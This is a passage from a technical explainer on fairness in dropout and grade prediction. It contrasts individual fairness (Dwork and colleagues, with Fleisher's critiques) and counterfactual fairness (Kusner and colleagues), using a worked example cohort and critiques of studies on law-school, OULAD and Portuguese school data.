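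Dwork and colleagues also consider a version of *D* that takes the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two students' probabilities for any outcome. A rise from 1% to 10% and a rise from 46% to 55% both count as 0.09 on the first measure, but they count as 2.3 and about 0.18 on the ratio measure. The ratio measure is stricter about rare outcomes. It also allows distances above 1, so the condition hardly restricts how a model treats very different students.

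Individual fairness rules out some abuses that statistical criteria allow. For example, the careless model satisfies independence by picking group B's students at random. It is certain to flag a group A student with a recorded score of 50, but has only a 25% chance of flagging a group B student with the same score. If the metric is based on recorded scores, the distance between these two students is zero, so the model violates individual fairness.

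A single pair of students is also enough to prove a violation, whereas an auditor may need thousands of students to show that two groups' error rates differ. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues take the defining feature of an individual notion of fairness to be that any violation should produce finite evidence, such as a pair of students.

Whether the score model passes depends on the metric. Its risk scores pass if the distance between two students is the difference in their recorded scores divided by 100. For example, a student who scored 50 has a risk of 40% and a student who scored 60 has a risk of 30%, so their distance and the difference in their risks are both 0.1. The two are equal for every pair of students, because risk falls by one percentage point for each additional point of recorded score.

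If distance is instead the difference in underlying preparation, the model fails the test. Two students with a preparation of 60 are at distance zero, but the one in group A has a 30% risk and the one in group B has a 40% risk. A model could pass by giving both a risk of 35%, which would be too high for the first student and too low for the second.

### Finding the best rule that satisfies the condition

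The score model's flags fail even on the recorded-score metric that its risk scores pass. The model flags every student who scored 50 and no student who scored 60, so their chances of a flag differ by 1, although the distance between them is only 0.1. Any fixed cutoff causes this problem when students just above and just below it are similar. Fleisher mentions a related argument by Johnson and Jordan that strictly requiring like cases to be treated alike would forbid ordinary age limits, such as a minimum driving age.

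Dwork and colleagues avoid sharp cutoffs by using lotteries. Their method finds the probabilities of each outcome that do the least expected harm while respecting the limit for every pair:

minimize the average expected loss, subject to *D*(*M*(*i*), *M*(*j*)) ≤ *d*(*i*, *j*) for all *i* and *j*

The loss function measures how bad each outcome would be for each student. The expected loss and the limits are both linear functions of the probabilities, so the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But the number of limits grows quickly with the number of students. The example cohort has 319,600 pairs of students, and the residential students in Yu and colleagues' study would make more than four billion.

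Suppose that missing a dropout is twice as bad as flagging a student who would have stayed. Without a fairness condition, the school should flag everyone with a risk above one-third. These are the same 300 students that the score model already flags. The table gives the best rule when the school must also meet the fairness condition. The distance between two students is the difference in their recorded scores, divided by the number in the first column.

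| Score difference divided by | Chance of a flag at a score of 40 | At 50 | At 60 | At 70 or 80 | Expected flags | Expected dropouts detected (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 90 | 37 |
| 40 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 225 | 93 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 300 | 130 |

Dividing the score difference by 100 makes the condition so strict that the school detects only 37 dropouts. Dividing by 10 treats students who are ten points apart as completely different, so the original cutoff satisfies the condition. Dwork and colleagues advise scaling the metric so that very dissimilar people are close to 1 apart. Dividing by 40 does this for the highest and lowest scorers in the cohort. All three metrics rank the pairs of students in the same order, but the choice of scale determines whether 90 or 300 students get help.

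Under the middle rule, two students who both scored 50 have the same 50% chance of a tutor, but one may get a tutor while the other does not. The condition guarantees only equal chances, which parents may not consider enough. Dwork and colleagues proved that the condition still holds after any later processing of the lottery's outcome, so a counsellor who acts on the drawn flags keeps the guarantee. A school that flagged everyone whose probability was at least 50% would lose it, because it would be replacing the draw with a cutoff on the probabilities.

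Dwork and colleagues intended two parties to divide the work. In their main example, an advertising network holds people's data and enforces the metric, while a credit card company chooses the loss function. The company can then pursue its own goals without the public having to trust it. A state education department and a software vendor could divide the work in the same way.

### At-risk students at George Mason University

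The need for a measure of similarity has discouraged researchers from using individual fairness. In *Towards Fair Educational Data Mining*, a 2020 study of George Mason University students, Hu and Rangwala tried to do without one. They required that a student's prediction stay nearly the same if only the student's gender or race were changed. Each student is thus compared with a hypothetical student who has the same grades but a different gender or race, whereas counterfactual fairness also accounts for any effect that change would have had on the grades.

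The researchers built a separate model for each course in five majors, using ten years of records. Each model used grades in earlier courses to predict whether a student would get less than a B. It consisted of two neural networks, one for each gender or racial group. Both networks made a prediction for every student, and training minimized:

loss = prediction error of the student's own network + λ × distance between the two networks' predictions

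A higher λ puts more weight on agreement between the networks. The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Neither network took group membership as an input, but the school would need to know each student's group to choose which network to use.

Hu and Rangwala compared their model with a logistic regression that had no fairness requirement. Each cell shows the logistic regression's result first and their model's second, with gender as the protected attribute.

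| Major | Accuracy | Gap in flag rates (percentage points) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 77% / 68% | 6.1 / 1.6 | 0.82 / 0.94 |
| Civil engineering | 68% / 64% | 8.4 / 1.7 | 0.75 / 0.98 |
| Computer science | 66% / 62% | 10.1 / 0.4 | 0.76 / 0.96 |
| Electrical engineering | 75% / 74% | 9.8 / 0.6 | 0.77 / 0.97 |
| Psychology | 78% / 79% | 1.9 / 0.2 | 0.96 / 1.00 |

Consistency, in the last column, is a common way to estimate individual fairness from data. For each student, the researcher finds the *k* most similar students, known as nearest neighbors, and calculates what share of them the model flags:

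consistency = 1 − average difference between a student's flag (1 or 0) and the share of their neighbors flagged

Hu and Rangwala's training method used no similarity metric, but their evaluation measured similarity with Gower's method. For a numerical feature, such as the grade in a particular course, two students' similarity is 1 minus the difference between their values as a fraction of the feature's range. For a categorical feature, it is 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The overall similarity is the average across features, with equal weights, so a physics grade counts as much as a history grade, whichever course the model is predicting.

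Consistency is weaker than the definition by Dwork and colleagues because it averages over students, so it can be high even when there is a serious violation that affects only some of them. If each student's neighbors in the example cohort are all the students with the same underlying preparation, the score model's consistency is about 0.87, even though the model flags every group B student with a preparation of 60 and no such student in group A. The average is high only because the model treats the two groups alike at the other three levels of preparation.

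Consistency also counts a student's nearest neighbors as similar however far away they are, even though a student with an unusual record may have no similar classmates. If the researcher finds neighbors using the same features as the model, consistency will not reveal any unfairness in those features. For example, the score model has a perfect consistency of 1 when recorded score is the metric.

A model that flags nobody has a consistency of 1 and a gap in flag rates of zero, which makes Hu and Rangwala's results hard to interpret. Their model's consistency in psychology was 0.996, so almost every student received the same prediction as their neighbors. The model may have learned to treat men and women alike, or it may have stopped flagging almost anyone. A detection rate would help settle this, but they report only accuracy, the gap in flag rates and consistency. They attribute the improvement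 in both fairness measures to a strong correlation between group and individual fairness, but nearly constant predictions would also improve both measures.

The results by race are even weaker for some majors. The civil engineering data included only 27 Black students, and about four of them would have been in the test set.

Hu and Rangwala also found, independently of these measures, that men at the university had lower average grades than women (2.86 compared with 3.15), but that women were more likely than men to get less than a B in some courses. A correction that always favored men would have been wrong in those courses, and they recommend checking each course separately.

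### Who counts as similar

What individual fairness requires depends mostly on the similarity metric. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes the similarity of two people as an "essentially contested construct", meaning that people reasonably disagree about what it consists of. According to Chinta and colleagues, for example, automated scorers tend to give lower marks to essays in African American Vernacular English than to essays in Standard American English. If the metric compares wording, two essays that make the same argument in different dialects are far apart, so individual fairness allows different marks, but if it compares arguments, the different marks are unfair.

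Fleisher argues that such choices require a moral judgment about fairness before anyone can apply the definition, and compares two imaginary universities to show this. At the first, a model trained on past admissions decisions prefers white applicants. The model is good at finding successful students because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The second university adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores to allow for possible bias in the test and unequal access to test preparation, and its model learns to do the same. Both models take race into account and both can satisfy individual fairness with a suitable metric, so distinguishing between them requires a prior view about which use of race is fair.

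Philosophers have long objected that the principle of treating like cases alike is empty until someone says which cases are alike. Dwork and colleagues accept that the similarity metric has to come from outside their theory. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. Where the truth about similarity is unknown, they would use the best approximation society can agree on. They also allow for deliberate adjustments, such as the extra SAT points that some admissions offices give to disadvantaged applicants.

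Fleisher considers the reply that individual fairness is still useful for applying moral judgments people have already made, and finds it promising. A school that has decided that poor schooling should not count against a student can express this with a metric that compares students by their underlying preparation. The school can then use the condition to find every pair of students for whom the model violates that commitment, which no counsellor could do by hand. Publishing the metric would also let parents see and challenge the school's decision. Accepting this reply means giving up the claim that individual fairness defines what fairness is, but the condition can be useful to a school without being a definition.

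Another objection is that a model can treat similar people similarly and still treat them all badly. Fleisher imagines an admissions system that rejects every applicant, and a risk tool whose makers raise everyone's score by the same amount for no reason. Both satisfy the condition. Fleisher rejects the reply that these systems are unjust or harmful but not unfair, arguing that a capable applicant rejected by the first system could properly call it unfair, and that a notion of fairness that permits obviously wrong decisions would be of little use for improving algorithms. Whether or not these systems count as unfair, a school cannot rely on the condition alone. Adding 20 percentage points to every risk score in the example cohort would preserve all the differences between students, but the score model would flag 700 students instead of 300.

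Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, challenges the idea that this approach treats students as individuals in any deeper sense. Some people object to group statistics because they want each person judged on their own qualities and circumstances, but Binns points out that individual fairness does not achieve this either. The score model gives a student a 40% risk because 40% of students with the same score drop out. That is still a generalization about a group, although the group is defined by score instead of race.

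Fleisher's last objection is that for some decisions no accurate metric can exist. A university is choosing between two applicants, Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and SAT scores. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The admissions committee cannot decide, and it still cannot decide after learning that Claire has retaken the SAT and scored 20 points higher. This seems reasonable, because 20 points do not settle how much community service is worth compared with scientific achievement.

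Suppose a metric gives each applicant's distance from an ideal student. The committee couldn't choose between Bridget and Claire at first, so their distances must be equal. It still couldn't choose after the new result, so Bridget's distance must also equal Claire's new distance. But the new result made Claire's application better, so her new distance must be smaller than her old one. No three numbers satisfy all these conditions. Fleisher concludes that when a decision involves values with no common scale, a numerical metric will misrepresent them. A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked might avoid the contradiction, but it would not measure how different two applicants are, so it would put weaker limits on how differently they could be treated.

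The argument depends on treating indecision as equal distance from an ideal. Fleisher says that the ideal student is only a convenience, but without it there is no clear reason why a committee that cannot choose between two applicants must place them equally far from a third. Individual fairness also requires only a limit on how differently two applicants may be treated, not a measure of their overall merit. A committee could decide that Bridget's and Claire's chances should differ by no more than five percentage points without deciding who is better. The objection is weaker for dropout prediction than for admissions, because in dropout prediction the school is estimating a single outcome rather than weighing several goals.

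Fleisher would still use individual fairness, but alongside statistical criteria. A clear violation of individual fairness is evidence that something is wrong, and statistical criteria can reveal a bias that appears only across many students.

### Learning a metric from human judgments

Even people who know what matters for a decision find it hard to express as a formula. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) gives the example of a recruiter who knows that a machine-learning researcher with many citations is about as strong as a programming-languages researcher with fewer. The recruiter can recognize such a pair but may be unable to put a number on the distance between any two candidates. Several researchers have therefore tried to infer a metric from simpler judgments.

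Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, ask experts only whether person *i* is more similar to person *j* or to person *k*. A previous method by Ilvento also used such questions, but it required perfect answers and a few numerical distances as well. Olson and colleagues allow for mistakes. They assume that an expert picks *j* with probability:

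1 ÷ (1 + exp[*d*²(*i*, *j*) − *d*²(*i*, *k*)])

If the squared distances are 1 and 3, for example, the expert picks the closer person about 88% of the time. If they are equal, the expert picks at random.

The method estimates a Mahalanobis distance, which works like ordinary straight-line distance except that it gives features different weights and can combine them. It first uses the experts' answers to roughly estimate the distances between people, then repeatedly adjusts the weights to make those answers as probable as possible. Olson and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the result approaches the true metric as the number of people grows. In their experiments, a model that was fair by the estimated metric was about equally fair by the true one.

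In the example cohort, a metric of this kind could recover differences in underlying preparation, but only if group membership is among the features. Let *G* be 0 for group A and 1 for group B. The difference in preparation between two students is then:

difference in recorded score + 10 × difference in *G*

For a group A student who scored 60 and a group B student who scored 50, the score difference is 10 and the difference in *G* is −1, so the total is zero. No weighting of the recorded score alone could give zero. A metric may have to use the protected attribute to measure two students as alike, which is why the title of Dwork and colleagues' paper includes the word "awareness".

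The method's guarantee assumes that experts' mistakes are random. Fleisher objects that human judgments of similarity are often biased in a consistent direction, and that asking more people does not remove an error they share. If counsellors compared students by their recorded scores and ignored the effect of poor schooling, the algorithm would learn the distance between recorded scores, and more answers would only reinforce the wrong metric. Fleisher recommends checking any learned metric against statistical criteria, which are less exposed to this kind of bias. In the cohort, the gap between flag rates of 25% and 50% would at least prompt someone to ask why the metric showed no problem.

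Cost is a further obstacle, because experts can compare only a small fraction of the possible pairs. Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, start from a few known pairs in a network, such as people linked by their activity on a website. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Train the model to make accurate predictions, with a penalty for representing known similar pairs differently.
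2. Use the model's representations to guess which other pairs are similar, and add the most probable ones to the list, along with some chosen at random.

The method includes random pairs because its guesses otherwise fall almost entirely on people who already appear in a known pair. In tests on six real networks, it improved individual fairness while keeping accuracy high. The penalty is a total over many pairs, so, like consistency, it does not guarantee that any particular pair is treated alike.

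The choice of starting pairs would matter in a school. If counsellors had compared only students from the same neighborhood, their list would contain few pairs of a group A student and a group B student. The method would have to estimate how similar such students are from their records, in which every group B student looks ten points less prepared than they are.

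## Counterfactual fairness: the same student in a different group

Individual fairness requires someone to decide which students are alike. Counterfactual fairness instead compares each student with the same student as they would have been in a different group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed the definition and tried it on the grades of American law students. Nobody can observe the other version of a student, so the comparison depends on a model of how group membership affects their record.

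### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations in which each observed variable depends on its causes. Some of these causes are background variables, such as talent or luck, that nothing else in the model affects and researchers usually cannot observe.

The example cohort needs only two equations. With *G* equal to 0 for group A and 1 for group B, they are:

recorded score = preparation − 10 × *G*

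the student drops out if *L* < 90 − recorded score

*L* stands for everything else in a student's life that affects dropping out. It is a number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. A student with a recorded score of 50 drops out if *L* is below 40, which has a 40% chance. Preparation and *L* are the background variables.

A graph can represent the equations, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. One arrow runs from group membership, *G*, to the recorded score, and another from the recorded score to dropping out. The descendants of *G* are the variables one can reach from it by following the arrows. They include the recorded score, dropping out and any prediction based on the score alone. Preparation is not a descendant of *G*, because group membership does not affect it in this model.

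### The three steps of a counterfactual

Kusner and colleagues use a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to work out what would have happened to a student in another group. For a group B student with a recorded score of 50, the steps are:

1. Infer the background variables from the student's record. The score is 10 points below preparation in group B, so the student's preparation is 60.
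2. Change the protected attribute and leave the background variables alone. *G* goes from 1 to 0, and preparation stays at 60.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the attribute. The recorded score becomes 60, so the score model's risk falls from 40% to 30% and the model no longer flags the student.

Hu and Rangwala's approach changes a student's group but keeps their grades the same. It would detect no unfairness here, because the score model does not use group membership and its predicted risk would stay at 40%. The counterfactual changes the score as well as the group, because the student would have had better schooling in group A. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which barriers in early education lower women's scores on a university entrance exam. To be counterfactually fair, the university must give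 each woman the chance of admission she would have had as a man, taking into account how being a man would have affected her exam score.

We can rarely infer the background variables exactly from real records. For example, two equally prepared students may get different scores because one slept badly. The first step therefore produces a range of possible preparation levels, each with a probability, and the third step produces a range of predictions.

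### The definition

Let *R*(*G* ← *g*′) be the risk score a student would have received if their group had been *g*′. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every possible record *x*, actual group *g*, other group *g*′ and risk score *r*:

Pr(*R*(*G* ← *g*) = *r* given *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*) = Pr(*R*(*G* ← *g*′) = *r* given *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*)

Both sides are conditional on the student's actual record and group, because these are the evidence for inferring the background variables. The two sides differ only in the group used to recompute the prediction.

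The score model violates counterfactual fairness for every student in the cohort, because each student's predicted risk would be 10 percentage points higher in group B than in group A. An auditor can also count how many decisions would change if each student were in the other group, a measure that *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes. Here, 100 of the 300 flagged students would lose their flag, and 100 of the 500 unflagged students would gain one.

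The score model's predictions are still correct. The group B student with a score of 50 has a 40% chance of dropping out, and the same student would have had a 30% chance in group A. Counterfactual fairness rules out this difference because group membership caused it, whether or not the predictions are accurate. Some researchers dispute that race or sex can be a cause in this sense, and others have proposed path-specific versions of the definition that allow group membership to affect predictions through some causal paths.

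Kusner and colleagues apply the test to each student because an average can hide discrimination. If a model raised half the students' risk scores because of their group and lowered the other half's by the same amount, the average effect would be zero.

### Predictions that do not depend on the attribute

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to predict only from variables that are not descendants of the protected attribute. Changing the attribute changes only its descendants, so these variables and any prediction calculated from them stay the same.

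The "preparation model" does this in the example cohort. It calculates each student's risk, in percent, as 90 minus their underlying preparation. The group B student with a recorded score of 50 has a preparation of 60, so their predicted risk is 30%. In group A, the student's preparation would still be 60, so the prediction would be the same.

A school cannot observe preparation directly, but in this cohort it could calculate it by adding 10 points to every recorded score in group B. The preparation model would then use both the protected attribute and one of its descendants, the score. It would still be counterfactually fair because the added points cancel the effect of group on the score. If someone changed only the group on the student's record, the calculated preparation would fall to 50 and the predicted risk would rise to 40%. The preparation model therefore satisfies counterfactual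 fairness but fails the simple label-swapping test, while the score model does the reverse.

The rule about descendants would let a model that protects only the student's race use the mother's race, because the student's race does not cause the mother's. Kusner and colleagues answer that anyone who protects race should also protect the characteristics that determine it.

The definition also does not require accuracy. Any function of preparation is counterfactually fair in the cohort, including one that gives everyone the same risk. The table compares the score model, whose risks match the true dropout rates, with two counterfactually fair models.

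| Preparation | Score model, A / B | Preparation model | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% / 50% | 40% | 45% |
| 60 | 30% / 40% | 30% | 35% |
| 70 | 20% / 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 80 | 10% / 20% | 10% | 15% |

The preparation model gives every group B student the risk they would have had in group A, which understates their actual risk by 10 points. The model in the last column is the most accurate that counterfactual fairness allows. Its errors are smaller, but it overstates every risk in group A by 5 points and understates every risk in group B by the same amount. Kusner and colleagues' training method would produce this model, because the method infers past students' background variables and fits their outcomes using only variables the attribute does not affect.

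With a threshold of 40%, both fair models flag the 100 least prepared students in each group. If the school wanted to flag 300 students, as the score model does, it could draw lots for the other 100 flags among the 200 students with a preparation of 60. It would then expect to detect 125 dropouts, compared with 130 under the score model. The loss is small, but 50 flags would move from group B students with a 40% chance of dropping out to group A students with a 30% chance.

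### When the most accurate model is fair

Counterfactual fairness reduces accuracy in the cohort because group membership affects the outcome as well as the recorded score. In the earlier college-admissions example, by contrast, poorer schooling lowered group B's scores but not its chances of staying in school, so the most accurate model used both score and group. That model is also counterfactually fair, unlike one that uses only the score, because the risk it predicts for each student depends only on preparation.

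Kusner and colleagues prove the same point with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else. An insurer that predicts accidents with a linear regression on car color alone therefore overcharges members of that race. Adding race to the regression corrects for the part of the color preference that is unrelated to driving. Leaving out the protected attribute can thus make predictions unfair even when the outcome itself is not.

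In a contrasting example, a university predicts its graduates' later success, and discrimination affects both their academic records and that success. A regression that uses gender will then reproduce the effect of discrimination on success, so it is not counterfactually fair.

### Three levels of assumptions

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a fair predictor. Each requires stronger assumptions than the one before and can use more of a student's record.

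| Level | What the predictor uses | What researchers must assume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed variables that the attribute does not affect | Which variables the attribute affects |
| 2 | Estimates of unobserved causes, such as preparation | How those causes and the attribute influence the observed variables, allowing for chance |
| 3 | The part of each observed variable that the attribute does not explain | An exact equation for each variable, with an error term |

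At Level 1, the example cohort has no usable input, because group membership affects the only one. The best available prediction is the overall dropout rate of 30% for everyone. A Level 2 model would estimate each student's preparation and allow for uncertainty if scores were noisy. A Level 3 model could subtract each group's average from its recorded scores. The averages are 65 in group A and 55 in group B, so a group A student who scored 60 and a group B student who scored 50, who have the same preparation, would both get −5.

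Data can contradict some parts of a causal model but can never confirm all of it. Even an experiment that randomly changed students' schooling would show only how the change affected groups of students, not what one particular student would have scored with different schooling. Kusner and colleagues therefore treat the model's equations as conjectures that researchers should revise when new data contradict them.

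### The law-school study

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), collected the data for the original study. According to LSAC's *Predictors of Bar Passage* (1998), it did so mainly because rumors that few examinees of color passed the bar exam were making potential applicants doubt whether law school was worth the cost. *A Forked River Runs Through Law* (2014) reports that the study covered 27,478 students who entered law school in 1991 and followed them through up to five attempts at the bar exam.

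Kusner and colleagues used records of 21,790 of these students from 163 schools. They predicted first-year law school grades from race, sex, LSAT score and earlier grade-point average (GPA). They believed that race and sex affected both LSAT score and GPA, so they could not build a Level 1 predictor.

For Level 2, they assumed that each student has an unobserved level of knowledge that affects GPA, LSAT score and first-year grades. Race and sex also affect all three, but not knowledge itself. The equation for GPA, for example, is:

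GPA = constant + effect of knowledge + effect of race + effect of sex + random error

They estimated these effects from the training data, inferred each student's probable knowledge, and used only that to predict first-year grades. For Level 3, they predicted GPA and LSAT score from race and sex alone, then used the prediction errors as inputs. Any student whose LSAT score was five points above the average for their race and sex had the same LSAT input, whatever that average was.

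The table gives each model's root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of the model's errors and gives extra weight to large ones.

| Model | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT score, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT score | 0.894 |
| Fair, Level 3 | GPA and LSAT score after removing the effects of race and sex | 0.918 |
| Fair, Level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

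None of these models predicts well, so the accuracy lost to fairness looks smaller than it is. Because the grades are standardized, guessing the average for everyone would give an error of about 1 or less. The Level 2 model loses at least two-fifths of the full model's improvement over that guess.

The name "knowledge" is also misleading. Because the causal model includes no effect of race on knowledge, it treats knowledge as equally distributed in every racial group. If unequal schools had taught some students less, the model would count the gap as an effect of race on test scores. Its estimate is closer to how much a student knows compared with others of the same race and sex.

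To test fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the Level 2 causal model was true and used it to generate records for the same students with a different race or sex. The predictions of the full and unaware models changed with race, though the unaware model's changed less. Changing sex made little difference, because the estimated effects of sex on GPA and LSAT score were small. The test cannot show whether the causal model is right, and the fair models were bound to pass it. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that researchers normally test causal methods under the methods' own assumptions, to see how well they work with limited data.

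### When the causal model leaves something out

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, asked how much unfairness could remain if the causal model left out a factor that affects two of its variables. They used the same law-school data but a different graph, in which race affects GPA and LSAT score, and GPA also affects LSAT score. The fair predictor relies on the assumption that the random errors in GPA and LSAT score are unrelated. The errors would be related if, for example, having a quiet place to study raised some students' GPAs and LSAT scores. The model's estimate of how much of a student's LSAT score was due to race would then be wrong.

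The data cannot reveal how strongly the errors are correlated, so Kilbertus and colleagues tried many values. For each one, they:

1. built a fair predictor as if the correlation were zero,
2. fitted a second causal model that included the correlation,
3. used the second model to generate each student's record with a different race, and
4. calculated the average squared difference between the fair predictor's results for the real and generated records.

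Unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero and then changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9. It was smaller for negative correlations. At every correlation value, it was lower than in ordinary models, with or without race as an input.

The comparison with ordinary models is weaker than it looks. For those models, Kilbertus and colleagues measured how far the predictions were from the fair predictor's, not how they would change with a student's race. A model can differ from the fair predictor just because it is more accurate, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. The experiment does show that a predictor can be perfectly fair under one causal model and unfair under another that differs only in a correlation nobody can check.

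### Adjusting predictions after training

Newer methods try to keep more of the information that Kusner and colleagues' predictors discard. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes one that averages a student's actual and counterfactual predictions, weighting each by the probability of its group. In the example cohort, a student with a preparation of 60 has a risk of 30% in group A and 40% in group B. The groups are the same size, so the method would predict a risk of 35% for the student in either group.

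*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a method that adjusts the output of an existing model. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. The method requires an estimate of each student's underlying ability. Under the paper's definition, a model is fair if students of equal ability have the same distribution of predictions in every group. Two students of equal ability need not get identical predictions, because chance events, such as a distracting neighbor, can affect their work.

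The method has four steps:

1. Sort students into narrow bands of estimated ability.
2. Within each band, rank each student's original prediction against those of other students in the same group.
3. Find the prediction at that rank in every group.
4. Give the student the average of those predictions, weighted by the size of each group.

Suppose a group B student's predicted grade is higher than those of 70% of the students in their group and ability band. The prediction at that rank is 2.7 in group B and 3.2 in group A. If 60% of students are in group A, the fair prediction is 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.4 × 2.7, or 3.0. A group A student at the same rank also gets 3.0.

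Generali Lince and colleagues tested the method on Black and white students in the law-school data. They compared it with predictions from ability alone and with an earlier method that equalizes the groups' overall distributions and ignores ability. Every result in the table is relative to the original model, so 1 means no change.

| Ability estimate | Method | RMSE | Gap at equal ability | Overall gap |
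|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 causal model | Ability alone | 1.086 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Level 2 causal model | Equalize overall distributions | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| Level 2 causal model | Rank within ability bands | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Neural network | Ability alone | 1.003 | 0.400 | 0.687 |
| Neural network | Equalize overall distributions | 1.024 | 16.600 | 0.007 |
| Neural network | Rank within ability bands | 1.002 | 0.200 | 0.769 |

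With the causal model's estimates of ability, the new method removed about 99% of the gap between equally able students and raised RMSE by 5.4%. Predicting from ability alone was slightly fairer but raised RMSE by 8.6%. The new method increases error less because it still distinguishes between equally able students whose records differ.

The same correction, applied to the same students, gave much less reassuring results when a neural network, a variational autoencoder, was used to estimate ability. The new method removed 80% of the gap at equal ability but left 77% of the overall gap between Black and white students. If ability is equally distributed in both groups, as the method assumes, removing the first gap completely would also remove the second. The neural network's estimates of ability probably differ by race. Generali Lince and colleagues regard this as a limitation, since bias can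 persist if the estimates still depend on the protected attribute.

The method could suit a college that buys its risk scores, because it requires neither retraining nor students' outcomes. But the college would have to use the protected attribute for every prediction, estimate ability in some other way, and have many students in each group and ability band. The guaranteed limit on unfairness shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of students, so halving it takes about eight times as many students.

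A college could instead make a partial correction. Averaging the original and fair predictions equally would leave a quarter of the original unfairness and add a quarter as much squared error as the full correction would.

### Counterfactual fairness on three education datasets

Kim and Kim tested Kusner and colleagues' approach on the law-school data, the social science module in OULAD and a set of grades from two Portuguese secondary schools. They used the existing Level 2 model for the law students. The other datasets had no established causal model, so they estimated one with the LiNGAM algorithm. LiNGAM assumes that effects are linear and that random errors do not follow a bell curve, which allows it to infer the direction of an effect from the data. They ignored effects with a weight below 0.1.

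They then built Level 1 predictors by dropping the protected attribute and all its estimated descendants:

- In OULAD, the attribute was disability. The algorithm estimated that disability lowered students' previous level of education, so they dropped both.
- In the mathematics data, the attribute was gender. They dropped it along with study time, free time, going out, weekday and weekend drinking, absences, family support, paid classes and the grades from the first two periods of the year.
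- In the data on Portuguese language classes, they dropped the same features except for family support and paid classes.

The table gives the results for the full, unaware and fair models, in that order. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which here measures how far apart two distributions of predictions are. The prediction quality figures are for logistic regression in OULAD and linear regression otherwise.

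| Data and attribute | Distance between distributions | Prediction quality |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, race and gender | 1.03 / 0.47 / 0.13 | RMSE 0.85 / 0.86 / 0.90 |
| OULAD, disability | 0.07 / 0.03 / 0.03 | AUC 0.65 / 0.65 / 0.62 |
| Mathematics, gender | 0.73 / 0.74 / 0.12 | RMSE 2.03 / 2.01 / 4.17 |
| Portuguese, gender | 0.75 / 0.63 / 0.10 | RMSE 1.20 / 1.19 / 2.82 |

In OULAD, leaving out disability accounted for nearly all the reduction in distance. Leaving out previous education as well reduced it by only another 0.0005, but lowered the AUC of a random forest from 0.71 to 0.65. Kim and Kim describe performance as similar for all three models, which understates this drop in AUC.

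### What the distance measures

These distances measure independence, although Kim and Kim present them as a test of counterfactual fairness. They compare the predictions for two observed groups, such as girls and boys, rather than comparing each girl's prediction with the one she would have received as a boy.

A Level 1 predictor uses nothing that the estimated causal model treats as an effect of gender, so changing a student's gender in that model cannot change the prediction. The distance between actual and counterfactual predictions would therefore be exactly zero. Kim and Kim report a distance of 0.12 for mathematics, which must reflect differences between the girls and boys in the data. With only 395 students, those differences could be due to chance.

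The distance also shrinks when a model's predictions vary less between students. A model that predicted the average grade for everyone would have a distance of zero, so part of the fall from 0.73 to 0.12 may be due to predictions lying closer to the average.

A direct test would calculate the difference between each student's actual and counterfactual predictions. *FairPFN* (2025) does this and reports the distribution of the differences, which can reveal a few badly affected students whom an average would hide. Kim and Kim asked whether counterfactual fairness gives individual students the same prediction regardless of group, but their distances cannot show whether it does.

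### Why the error in mathematics doubled

RMSE for mathematics rose from 2.03 to 4.17 on a 20-point scale. The loss of the two earlier grades is a more likely explanation than the one Kim and Kim suggest, which is that student performance depends heavily on gender and the models relied on information related to it. Leaving out gender alone changed the error by only 0.02.

Cortez and Silva (2008), who collected the data, had already measured how much the earlier grades matter in *Using Data Mining to Predict Secondary School Student Performance*. Their mathematics models had errors between 1.75 and 2.09 with both earlier grades, and between 3.90 and 4.46 with neither. Using the second-period grade as the prediction gave an error of 2.01, while predicting the average for everyone gave 4.59. An error of 4.17 is therefore normal for a model without earlier grades, whether or not it was designed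 to be fair. The same is true of the Portuguese language classes, where their models without earlier grades had errors between 2.67 and 2.93.

Kim and Kim had to drop the grades because their graph has an arrow from gender to study time and another from study time to the first-period grade. Level 1 excludes every descendant of the attribute, however small the attribute's effect on it. Suppose girls studied more and therefore had first-period grades half a point higher. A Level 1 model would discard the whole grade, including the information it contains about a student's grasp of mathematics. A Level 3 model would subtract half a point from each girl's grade and keep the rest, which assumes that half a point is the right correction for every girl. Kim and Kim plan to try stronger causal assumptions in future work.

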